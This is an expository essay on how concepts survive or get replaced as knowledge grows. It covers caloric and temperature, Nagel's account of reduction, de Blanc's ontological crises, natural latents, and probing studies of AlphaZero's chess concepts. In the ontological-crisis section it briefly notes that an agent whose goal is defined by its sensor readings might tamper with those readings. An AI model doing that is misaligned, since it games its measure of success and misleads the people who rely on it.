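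The objection is weaker when researchers fix the model's penalties in advance. Ho and colleagues registered their main predictions before collecting the data, with the same penalty for keeping any obstacle in mind, and only later fitted versions with adjustable settings. Chen and colleagues' falling-ball experiment reused settings from an earlier one. But researchers still have other choices. No independent evidence shows that the penalty for keeping an obstacle in mind should equal the penalty for taking one step, and Correa and colleagues could compare several search methods and see which fitted best. Chen and colleagues also fitted their model's settings separately to each measure in the maze experiments.

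*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) assumes that people plan with value-guided construals and works backward from their behavior to infer their biases of attention. An inferred bias explains little unless it predicts what the same person will do in a new task, because otherwise it only redescribes the choices it was inferred from.

Models with fixed penalties can also make predictions that are clearly wrong. Lieder and Griffiths describe experiments in which people earn points for correct judgments, such as whether more dots are moving left or right. Researchers can calculate how long someone should watch before answering to earn points as fast as possible, and people watch for longer than that. One could explain this by adding an extra penalty for mistakes, but that penalty would need support from another experiment.

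## Temperature and caloric: whether better knowledge refines or replaces a concept

In the maze experiments, a planner could leave obstacles out but couldn't invent a new kind of concept. Scientists have invented new kinds of concepts many times, sometimes keeping the old concept and sometimes replacing it. In the study of heat, they kept the concept of temperature but abandoned caloric.

Around 1800, most scientists explained heat with two quantities. Temperature measured how hot a body was. Caloric was a weightless fluid that flowed from hot bodies to cold ones and warmed whatever it entered. During the nineteenth century, physicists came to explain heat by the motion of molecules, and they kept the concept of temperature but gave up caloric.

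Caloric theory worked well for many experiments. A kilogram of water at 80 °C mixed with a kilogram at 20 °C ends up at about 50 °C because, according to the theory, the cold water gains the caloric that the hot water loses. In the theory, nothing could create or destroy caloric, so a body in a given state had to contain a definite amount of it.

Friction was the problem for the caloric theory. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon with a blunt tool produced heat for as long as horses kept turning the cannon. In the 1840s James Joule measured how much heat a given amount of stirring produces. In modern units, warming a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius takes about 4,200 joules, which either a flame or a stirring paddle can supply.

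Heating water over a flame and stirring it can bring it to the same final state. In caloric theory, caloric flows in only from the flame, so the heated water should contain more of it than the stirred water. But the molecules are doing the same things in both cases, so no calculation from them could give two different amounts of caloric. Caloric is therefore not a function of the microstate, as temperature is.

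Energy and entropy each took over part of caloric's role. Energy behaves as caloric was supposed to when bodies exchange heat without doing any work, and entropy partly does so in engines. Sadi Carnot argued in 1824 that caloric drives an engine by falling from a hot body to a cold one, as water drives a mill, with none lost on the way. But an ideal engine that takes in 600 joules of heat at 600 kelvin turns 300 joules into work and releases only the other 300 as heat, at 300 kelvin. Entropy, which here is heat divided by the temperature at which it flows, passes through the engine without loss, since one joule per kelvin enters and one leaves.

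### Deriving an old theory from a new one

Philosophers of science call the relation between temperature and molecular motion a reduction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction*, most of them understand reduction as conservative, meaning that if heat reduces to molecular motion and the motion is real, then heat is real too. In other cases the new theory eliminates something the old theory posited, as the oxygen theory of burning eliminated phlogiston. Some philosophers count this as reduction too.

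The best-known account of reduction comes from Ernest Nagel, who held that a theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other's. The two theories may use different words, so the derivation may also need "bridge laws" to connect them. For a gas of N molecules, mechanics gives

pressure × volume = ⅔ × N × average kinetic energy

and experiments give

pressure × volume = N × k × T

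where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Mechanics has no word for temperature, so the derivation needs the bridge law

average kinetic energy = 3/2 × k × T

The experimental gas law follows from kinetic theory once a bridge law links temperature to the average translational kinetic energy of the molecules, which is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ joules per molecule at 300 kelvin. Nagel also required that bridge laws be well established and that the new theory help to extend or correct the old one. Otherwise anyone could "reduce" a theory by inventing suitable bridge laws.

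Caloric can't have a bridge law of this kind, because one state of the water would need two values. A looser account of reduction, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy associates with Kemeny and Oppenheim, requires only that the new theory explain what the old one explained. Molecular theory explains why mixed water ends up at 50 °C, so by that standard it comes close to reducing caloric theory as well. Nagel's account is more useful here because it distinguishes temperature from caloric.

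But strict derivation fails even in textbook cases. Under Galileo's law, falling bodies accelerate at a constant rate, whereas Newton's theory implies that gravity is about 0.3 percent weaker at a height of 10 kilometres than at the surface. Kenneth Schaffner answered that the new theory implies a corrected version of the old one. The smaller the correction, the stronger the case for calling it a reduction. Endicott describes Schaffner and several later philosophers as placing theory changes on a continuum from reduction to replacement. Caloric theory belongs somewhere in the middle, since physicists kept its rule for mixing but abandoned the idea that heat is a fluid.

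### Where the reduction of temperature is incomplete

The bridge law for temperature holds only under certain conditions, one of which is equilibrium. In a fluorescent lamp, the electrons have the energies of a gas at around 11,000 kelvin while the vapour around them is only warm, so the lamp's contents have no single temperature.

The law also fails for some systems in equilibrium. The electrons in a piece of copper at room temperature have, on average, about 100 times the kinetic energy the law predicts, because quantum mechanics prevents them from all having low energy at once. The light inside a hot oven also has a temperature, although its photons have no mass.

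Physicists have a more general definition that covers all these systems:

1/T = increase in entropy per unit of added energy

Temperature therefore survived, but it is not simply average kinetic energy. Its general definition also relies on entropy, which depends on how one groups the microstates.

### Goals stated in an old model

An agent whose goals mention a concept can't drop it for a better one as easily as an observer that only makes predictions can. De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) gives the example of an agent that has to keep a region at a set temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms aren't clearly defined objects, it no longer knows which states meet its goal.

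De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists. Designers could avoid the crisis by stating the goal in terms of the agent's sensor readings, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this solution because designers care about the world itself and the agent might tamper with the readings.

His own method looks for a translation φ that gives, for each state of the new model, a probability for each state of the old one. The value of a new state s is then an average of the old values:

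U_new(s) = sum over old states of φ(old state | s) × U_old(old state)

A second translation goes from old to new. Together, the two translations should let either model stand in for the other. If the agent translates its state into the other model, predicts the effect of an action there and translates the result back, it should get the prediction its own model gives. The two models should also make the same predictions about what the agent will see. A program adjusts both translations to make the total mismatch, measured by KL divergence, as small as it can.

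De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells and then learns that there are five. It can step left or right and see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. The last column of the table applies his translation to a different goal, standing in the left half of the four-cell corridor.

| New cell | Matching old cell | Value for "right end" | Value for "left half" |
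|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal carries over perfectly, but the second doesn't, because the middle cell of five belongs to neither half. The translation gives that cell half the value, but the old goal doesn't imply that standing there is half as good.

The translation also makes errors in the middle of the corridor. A step right from new cell 2 leads to new cell 3. Translated into the old model, this is a step from old cell 2 to old cell 3. Old cell 3 then translates back to new cell 4 with a probability of 72 percent and to new cell 3 with a probability of 28 percent. De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the two ends of the corridor, but the round trip recovers the middle cell only 28 percent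 of the time.

Even the original goal is ambiguous. The right end of the old corridor was also the cell three steps from the left end, but these are different cells in the new corridor. The old model doesn't determine which one the designers meant. De Blanc thinks the right end is the more natural reading, and the translation gives the same result because the agent can see the end of the corridor.

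The program reached different solutions from different random starts, and he reports the best of ten. He calls the method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. The search for the smallest mismatch also produces a translation even if the old concept has no counterpart. An agent whose goal was to store caloric would get an answer, and it could detect that something was wrong only from the size of the remaining mismatch.

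### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell look for conditions that guarantee a translation. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as the exact states of the air in opposite corners of a room. A quantity Λ is a natural latent over them if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂

As with the die's bias and the two batches of rolls, neither part helps to predict the other once Λ is known, and either part alone is enough to work out Λ. Temperature nearly meets both conditions for air in equilibrium. Chaos makes distant parts of the air almost independent once the temperature is known, and a cubic micrometre of air contains about 25 million molecules, whose speeds would be enough to work out the temperature to within about 0.05 degrees.

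Suppose Alice uses Λ, while Bob makes the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ with another quantity, Λ_B, that also satisfies mediation. The theorem then implies that Λ is a function of Λ_B.

If the conditions hold exactly, X₁ and X₂ are independent for Bob once he knows Λ_B, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But these two are always equal, and a quantity can be independent of itself only if it doesn't vary. Λ_B therefore fixes the value of Λ. If the conditions hold only approximately, Bob's remaining uncertainty about Λ is at most the error in mediation plus twice the error in redundancy.

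The theorem helps to explain why part of caloric theory survived. Suppose an observer measures how far a hot body cools and how far a cold body next to it warms. If the observer knows what the bodies are made of and how heavy they are, either measurement gives the amount of heat that passed between them. Once the observer knows that amount, the only uncertainty left in the two measurements comes from unrelated errors. The heat transferred is thus approximately a natural latent, and any theory that predicts these measurements equally well and explains the link between them must have a counterpart for it. In molecular theory, that counterpart is the energy transferred. The argument doesn't extend to the fluid that caloric theory says is stored inside each body.

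### When the stronger observer predicts better

The guarantee only requires Alice and Bob to agree about X₁ and X₂, so it still holds if more computing power helps Bob predict other things. If the extra power helps him predict X₁ and X₂ themselves, the theorem no longer applies, and even a fairly small disagreement can matter.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* demonstrates this with a channel whose input is a million random bits. One agent is almost sure that the output copies the input, and the other is almost sure that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's theory a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰, so about 50 bits of evidence would be enough to change either agent's mind. But the first agent's natural latent is the whole million-bit message, while the second's is empty. Both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

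Several readers doubted that this was a flaw. One pointed out that a short paper reporting a decisive experiment can change how a researcher models the entire brain, so a little evidence should sometimes change an observer's concepts completely. Another suggested that a realistic agent would keep the two theories separate and work out different concepts for each.

A related result, *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution*, applies to an observer who is undecided between theories. If a quantity is a natural latent for that observer however they weight the theories, it is approximately a natural latent under each theory separately. A physicist in 1840 who couldn't choose between caloric and molecular motion could have used this as a reason to trust temperature.

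The proof also shows that a stronger observer doesn't have to agree with a weaker one about everything. It uses only Bob's own probabilities, and the only property of Alice's concept it requires is redundancy. If Bob also expects f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) to match, then whatever he uses to explain the link between the two parts must determine their common value, even if he has found other connections that Alice missed.

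More computing power affects the two conditions differently. A stronger observer can run every test that a weaker one can, so if the weaker observer has checked that two readings match, the stronger one will find the same match in the same data. Mediation is less secure. The weaker observer may believe that nothing else connects the two parts only because its tests weren't powerful enough to find another connection.

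Suppose a program starts a simulated gas from one of 2¹⁰⁰ known starting states, with various energies, and runs it until it looks disordered. An observer with limited computing power finds that the two halves of the box have the same temperature and seem otherwise unrelated. An unbounded observer could simulate every possible start and identify the actual one from either half alone. Its natural latent is the starting state, which determines everything in both halves. The claim that the halves are otherwise unrelated is therefore false, but the temperature is still a function of the starting state.

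### Does the observer choose the reduction?

Some critics of the natural abstraction hypothesis accept this mathematics but doubt that the important quantities in nature meet its conditions regardless of the observer. They argue that even the reduction of temperature, the standard example of a successful one, involves choices by the observer. In classical physics a gas has a continuum of possible microstates, so to count them someone has to divide them into cells. The entropy depends on the size of the cells, which classical physics doesn't determine.

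Temperature doesn't, however. If V(E) is the volume of possible states at energy E and w is the size of a cell, then

entropy = k × ln(V(E)/w) = k × ln V(E) − k × ln w

Changing w adds the same amount to the entropy at every energy, so the increase in entropy per unit of added energy does not change. Similarly, learning to tell Jaynes's two kinds of argon apart changes the entropy that physicists assign to a mixture of them but not its temperature.

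The critics have a better case about the choice of what to include in the system. In some crystals, atomic nuclei take minutes to exchange energy with the vibrations of the atoms around them. Such a crystal can have two temperatures over a few seconds but only one over a few hours. An observer therefore has to choose a timescale, but that choice depends on the question being asked, not on the observer's computing power.

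Two of the critics' other objections don't involve choices. The first is that the reduction, like Wolfram's account of the second law, needs an orderly start to explain why temperatures even out only towards the future. Physicists therefore assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, which is true or false whoever claims it. The second is about a gap in a standard derivation of equilibrium, which ignores the forces between particles even though thermodynamics also works for liquids and solids, where those forces are strong.

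The critics also argue that theories at different scales don't fit together smoothly. In Newton's theory, for example, the mass of a whole is the sum of the masses of its parts, but in Einstein's it need not be. A helium nucleus is about 0.75 percent lighter than the protons and neutrons that form it. The theory of light rays predicts infinite brightness along the curved line of light that sometimes appears at the bottom of a cup, while wave theory predicts narrow fringes of finite brightness. The critics conclude that physics may be a patchwork of theories, each with its own concepts.

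These examples are compatible with refinement over a limited range. Away from the bright line, light rays predict well, and wave theory explains why. Adding up masses is accurate enough for weighing groceries. But the theorem on natural latents doesn't show that one set of concepts will work at every scale, and the critics' doubts about this are reasonable.

### A test for an old concept

We can predict whether more computing power would refine a concept or replace it by checking whether a weaker observer can calculate the same value for the concept from each of two separate parts of the world. If so, a stronger observer that explains the connection between those parts must have a counterpart for the concept. Temperature passes this test, since readings from opposite corners of a room in equilibrium match.

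The agreement also has to hold in situations that nobody has tried yet, and caloric fails this requirement. One can estimate how much caloric some water has gained by measuring the heat that went in, or the heat that comes out as it cools back to its starting temperature. The two estimates agree for water warmed over a flame but not for water warmed by stirring it with a paddle. People discovered this through experiments, but an observer with the molecular theory and enough computing power could have found it by simulating the paddle.

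A concept can imply that some patterns are present in the data and that others are absent. More computing power can't remove a pattern that a weaker observer has correctly found, but it can reveal one that the weaker observer missed. "This gas is at 300 kelvin" is therefore safer than "these million bits are independent coin tosses", which becomes false for an observer that can find the seed of the generator that produced them.

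The last part of the test is whether the stronger observer can calculate the old concept from its new model in a feasible time, which the theorem doesn't guarantee. If it can't, the concept survives only in principle. A concept that passes the whole test may still go out of use, as the moving patterns of rule 54 apparently did once networks could simulate the rule.

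## AlphaZero's chess concepts: what a superhuman learner represents

The history of heat shows what happened to people's concepts as their knowledge grew. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, lets us compare human concepts with those of a learner that reliably beats the best human players. It learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure. For each position, the network gives each move a probability and estimates how the game will end. The search uses the network to explore possible continuations before choosing a move. During training, the network learns to predict which moves the search will favour and who will win. It therefore becomes a summary of what a much longer calculation would find, and researchers can examine it to see what the summary contains.

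### Two predictions

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Evan Hubinger (2019) explains why Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, expected a learner's concepts to become clearer to people and then stranger as the learner became more capable. In Olah's view, the simplest models, such as linear regressions, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger ones are confusing because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on muddled substitutes. Stronger models have clearer concepts; Olah found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet, for example. He expected this trend to continue up to about human-level performance, after which the concepts would be "still crisp but now quite alien".

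In the comments on Hubinger's post, a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a similar program for Go, would fall on this curve. Olah, who called his answer wild speculation, thought the program must have abstractions that human players lack, but he hoped people could learn them with effort. He expected the effort to increase gradually as programs improved. Hubinger added that the decline might depend on the observer, since a person assisted by AI might still understand concepts that a person alone could not.

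Minyoung Huh and colleagues made a different prediction in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They argued that as neural networks become more capable, their representations become more alike and approach a shared model of reality. Part of their evidence was that larger vision models and larger language models match more closely in which items they represent as similar.

Both predictions could be true, because machines could become more like one another and less like people. This raises three separate questions: whether strong learners have human concepts, whether people can learn the machine concepts they lack, and whether strong learners share concepts with each other.

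In a later review of the same post, Daniel Filan thought the evidence for even the first part of Olah's curve was weak. A network may use simple concepts that are still hard to find, just as neuroscientists can't read a person's concepts from the wiring of the brain. Filan also pointed out that nobody seemed to know whether Go programs had learned the mathematical theory of the late endgame. This would be a good test, because the endgame is the only part of Go with a satisfactory mathematical theory.

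### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked in AlphaZero for concepts that people already had. They defined a concept as a rule that assigns a number to every position. One rule gives 1 if the player still has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Others come from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program whose formulas score features such as king safety.

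For each concept, they trained a linear probe, which estimates the concept's value from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. They typically used 100,000 positions to train a probe and another 30,000 to test it. They repeated this at each of the network's 20 main layers and at many stages of its training. The probe is a linear observer, so its success measures V-information.

The probes could read many human concepts from the trained network, but they did poorly on the raw board and on the untrained network. For many concepts, the probes' accuracy rose sharply after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Within the trained network, it typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. McGrath and colleagues also worked out how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. By 128,000 steps, these piece values were close to those in chess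 books.

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion who worked on the study, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He noticed that the program learned what the pieces were worth before it learned about attacks on the king. The probes and the piece values showed a similar order.

These results are better evidence of shared concepts than similar findings for image classifiers and language models, which learn from material that people made. But some of the concepts, such as being in check, are part of the rules, so any competent player would need them. A probe shows that a concept's value can be read from the network's activity, but not that the network uses it. Researchers also have to choose the concepts in advance, so probes can't discover unfamiliar ones. McGrath and colleagues also broke down the network's activity without choosing concepts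 first, but they couldn't explain most of what they found in the later layers.

There were also signs of divergence. As AlphaZero improved, its network matched Stockfish's formula for threats more closely at first, then less closely. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's score for material also became harder to read from the later layers. Olah's curve has the same rise and fall, but Stockfish's formula only approximates what people mean by a threat, so AlphaZero may simply have developed a better version of the same concept.

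One set of errors suggests that a program's way of calculating affects its concepts. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall score was furthest off. In all 12 extreme cases where the estimate favoured White too much, White could capture Black's queen in an exchange. They hypothesise that the errors come from a difference in search. Stockfish searches further when an exchange is in progress, so its scoring formula doesn't need to account for the next capture. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through the exchange, so its network has to account for the captures still to come. If this explanation is right, the two programs summarise the same position differently because they divide the calculation differently between search and evaluation.

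### Extracting unfamiliar concepts

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero had and people didn't. They began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero chose different moves. One version was rated 75 points higher on the Elo scale of playing strength, so it would be expected to score about 61 percent against the other. Concepts that explain these different choices are probably ones AlphaZero learned late in training.

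For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred with worse lines that its search had considered. At each step of a line, a layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, z. Schut and colleagues represent a concept by another list, v, which gives a weight to each number in z. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a score, written v · z. They look for a v that satisfies

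v · z(preferred line, step t) ≥ v · z(worse line, step t)

at every step t. Among the lists that do, they choose the one whose weights have the smallest total size, which tends to leave most weights at zero. (A list of nothing but zeros satisfies the condition trivially, so it has to be excluded.) For a concept that helps a player avoid something, they reverse the inequality.

In the invented example below, the layer has only three numbers, and each line has only one step.

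| Comparison | Preferred line | Worse line |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2, 5, 1 | 3, 1, 1 |
| Second | 4, 3, 2 | 1, 1, 6 |

The second number is higher for the preferred line in both comparisons, so the weights 0, 1, 0 satisfy the condition. The first number is not higher in the first comparison, and the third is not higher in the second. A real layer can have 16,384 numbers, and the method compares each preferred line with several worse ones that branch off at different points.

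Schut and colleagues assume that concepts correspond to weighted sums, and they acknowledge that their method may miss others. It would not detect a concept that worked like the parity of three coins, even if AlphaZero used that concept constantly.

### Filtering for teachability and novelty

This search produces many candidates, including familiar ideas and patterns that apply to only one position. Schut and colleagues therefore tested whether they could teach each candidate to another program. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained another copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

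Students learned a concept faster from its own examples than from random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that otherwise takes 10,000 to 250,000 training steps of self-play. They also improved more on random positions than students trained on random positions, so part of the benefit was general. This stage removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts.

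Schut and colleagues next filtered the concepts for novelty. They recorded how AlphaZero's network responded to positions from its own games and from grandmasters' games, then tried to rebuild each concept from the main patterns in each set of responses. They kept a concept only if the responses to AlphaZero's games gave the more accurate reconstruction, however many patterns they used. This removed 27.1 percent of the remaining candidates, so about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates would pass both filters.

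The researchers had chosen which layers to search by comparing how many independent patterns of activity AlphaZero's games and human games produced in each. In one late layer, AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 and human games produced 7,857, a difference of about 5 percent. The board positions were no more varied in AlphaZero's games, so variety in the input doesn't explain the difference.

Both comparisons use AlphaZero's network to represent human chess as well as its own. They can show that an idea is unusual in human games, but grandmasters may understand ideas they rarely get to play. Asking grandmasters to solve the positions was therefore the best check on novelty.

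### Testing four grandmasters

Four grandmasters took part, all current or former world champions. Each first tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's choice.

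| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25 to 47 percent. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12.

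That standard error looks too small. With eight gains, three ties and two losses, and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the ordinary standard error across the 13 concepts would be at least 0.3. If each concept's score was as likely to fall as to rise, at least eight of the ten scores that changed would rise about one time in 18. The result is encouraging but could be partly luck, and Schut and colleagues call it only a proof of concept.

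It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Studying the solutions may have taught them to look for strange moves in general, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier by chance. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities, though they think such experienced players would be less susceptible to the first. A control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles could have tested this, but the study had none.

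### What the filters leave out

The study's main result is that people can probably learn some of the concepts that only AlphaZero had. We can't tell from the study what fraction of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers had already removed concepts that another program failed to learn. The 97.6 percent figure also doesn't measure how alien AlphaZero is, because the rejected candidates included familiar ideas and patterns too narrow to be useful. Nobody knows how many were important concepts that are hard to teach.

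The student was also an earlier version of AlphaZero, with the same design. Something that is easy for it to learn may be hard for a person, and vice versa. Selecting concepts this way makes the study a poor test of the far end of Olah's curve, where useful concepts take more effort to learn than anyone can give. It is better evidence about the start of the decline, where he expected unfamiliar concepts to be learnable with effort. One grandmaster described the positions as "very complicated", and another found an idea hard to spot even after seeing the solution.

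The study doesn't isolate computing power either. Schut and colleagues list three possible sources of superhuman play: raw computation, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge people don't have. They focus on the last two. AlphaZero differs from a grandmaster in its experience and how it learns, as well as in how much it can calculate. But the experiments suggest that knowledge can replace some calculation. The student programs learned to find moves they had previously missed, although they were tested on their networks' first choices, without any search.

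### New concepts or new combinations?

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king. In the main line of AlphaZero's analysis, White later gives up a queen, usually valued at 9 points, for a knight and a bishop, usually valued at 6 together. White is better after this sacrifice, but would be losing if the pawn were still on its original square.

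Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing pieces. According to Schut and colleagues, combining these ideas in such positions was new. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

Schut and colleagues suspect that people and AlphaZero differ mainly in which concepts they apply to which positions. People learn general principles, such as keeping the queen and protecting the king, and these make some good moves look wrong. AlphaZero started without such principles. On this account, its concepts refine human ones, so the value of a queen remains a useful approximation but has more exceptions than people had recognised.

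Any description of a new concept in ordinary chess language will make it sound like a combination of old ones, because the words already refer to known ideas. Schut and colleagues raise this problem and say that a truly new concept might need a new word. They also admit that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for one concept have in common, so they mapped how their concepts related to familiar ones. They found that the concept in the bishop puzzle was linked to White's control of space. This link shows that the two concepts are related, but not that one can be defined in terms of the other. Mathematicians face the same difficulty with proofs produced by AI, since checking that a proof is correct doesn't settle whether its ideas are new.

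### Human concepts in a network that doesn't search

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, make the stronger claim that chess networks think less like humans as they become more capable. They studied a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level without search. They trained probes to detect six concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts, which are secure squares for a knight deep in enemy territory. In the early layers, the best probes were right about 80 to 85 percent of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent.

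But this comparison is between layers of a single network, not between weaker and stronger networks. Late layers select the move, and by then the network may have discarded facts about the position that it no longer needs. The results are therefore weak evidence about how concepts change as ability grows.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 expert-labelled positions from Chess960, a version of chess that shuffles the pieces' starting places so that memorised openings are useless. Probes trained on ordinary chess did worse on these positions. For knight outposts, the main method's accuracy fell from 84 to 72 percent. They describe the overall drop as 10 to 20 percent and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns. The detailed results for the main method show drops of 4 to 11 percentage points across the six concepts.

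These figures are uncertain because the datasets were small. The most flexible of the three kinds of probe did worst, at 57 to 67 percent on ordinary chess, even though it had access to more of the network's activity. With enough examples, a more flexible probe should usually do at least as well as a simpler one. The flexible probe's low scores suggest that the probes had too few examples to learn from, so the accuracies may understate what the network represents.

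### Do capable learners converge?

McGrath and colleagues' study also contains some evidence about whether learners become alike. They trained AlphaZero four times from different random starts and compared the resulting versions' preferences in the Ruy Lopez opening. Many experts think Black has two equally good replies, moving a knight or a pawn.

| Training run | Probability of the knight move | Probability of the pawn move |
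|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 89.2% |
| 2 | 92.8% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 85.8% |

Each run settled firmly on one reply, but the runs didn't all settle on the same one. So even identical programs with the same amount of training can learn different habits when the choice makes little difference to the result. This is consistent with the view that learners converge on the concepts that matter most for winning.

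AlphaZero's choice of first move also developed differently from people's. AlphaZero began with all 20 legal first moves about equally likely, an entropy of 4.32 bits, which fell to 2.86 bits with training. In recorded human games, the entropy rose from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 bits in top-level play at the end of the twentieth century. McGrath and colleagues don't know why the trends differ. One possible reason is that the human records come mostly from fairly strong players, whereas AlphaZero's include its games as a beginner.

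Comparing networks' internal concepts is harder than comparing their moves, because the answer depends on the measure. Suppose one network stores the results of three coin tosses, and another stores the first two results and the parity of all three. Each network's contents determine the other's, so an observer with unlimited computing power would call them equivalent. A linear observer can predict the first two numbers perfectly but the third not at all, so its average score is two-thirds. The networks also differ in which sets of tosses they represent as similar. Changing only the first coin changes one number in the first network and two in the second.

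As Almudévar and Ortega explain, the standard measures differ in which transformations they ignore. Linear regression treats two representations as the same if each can be computed from the other using weighted sums. Procrustes analysis allows only rotations and reflections, so it finds a difference if one network stretches a single direction tenfold. Other common measures compare the distances between items. If a score like this rises as networks get larger, the networks may be learning more of the same things, or they may be using more similar formats to store what they already had in common. The kind of evidence Huh and colleagues used can't distinguish between these explanations without further tests.

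Another approach, called stitching, connects the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small translator and measures how well the combination performs. Almudévar and Ortega show that the test must run in both directions, because one network may contain everything another needs but not vice versa. If stitching one way keeps 95 percent of the original accuracy and stitching the other way keeps 60 percent, their overall similarity score is 0.6.

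Translating in both directions could also help test Olah's prediction. If a stronger chess network has refined a weaker one's concepts, a simple translator should recover the weaker network's concepts from the stronger one's, but not the reverse. If the stronger network has replaced those concepts, translation should fail in both directions. Failure would not be conclusive, though, because a more powerful translator might succeed.
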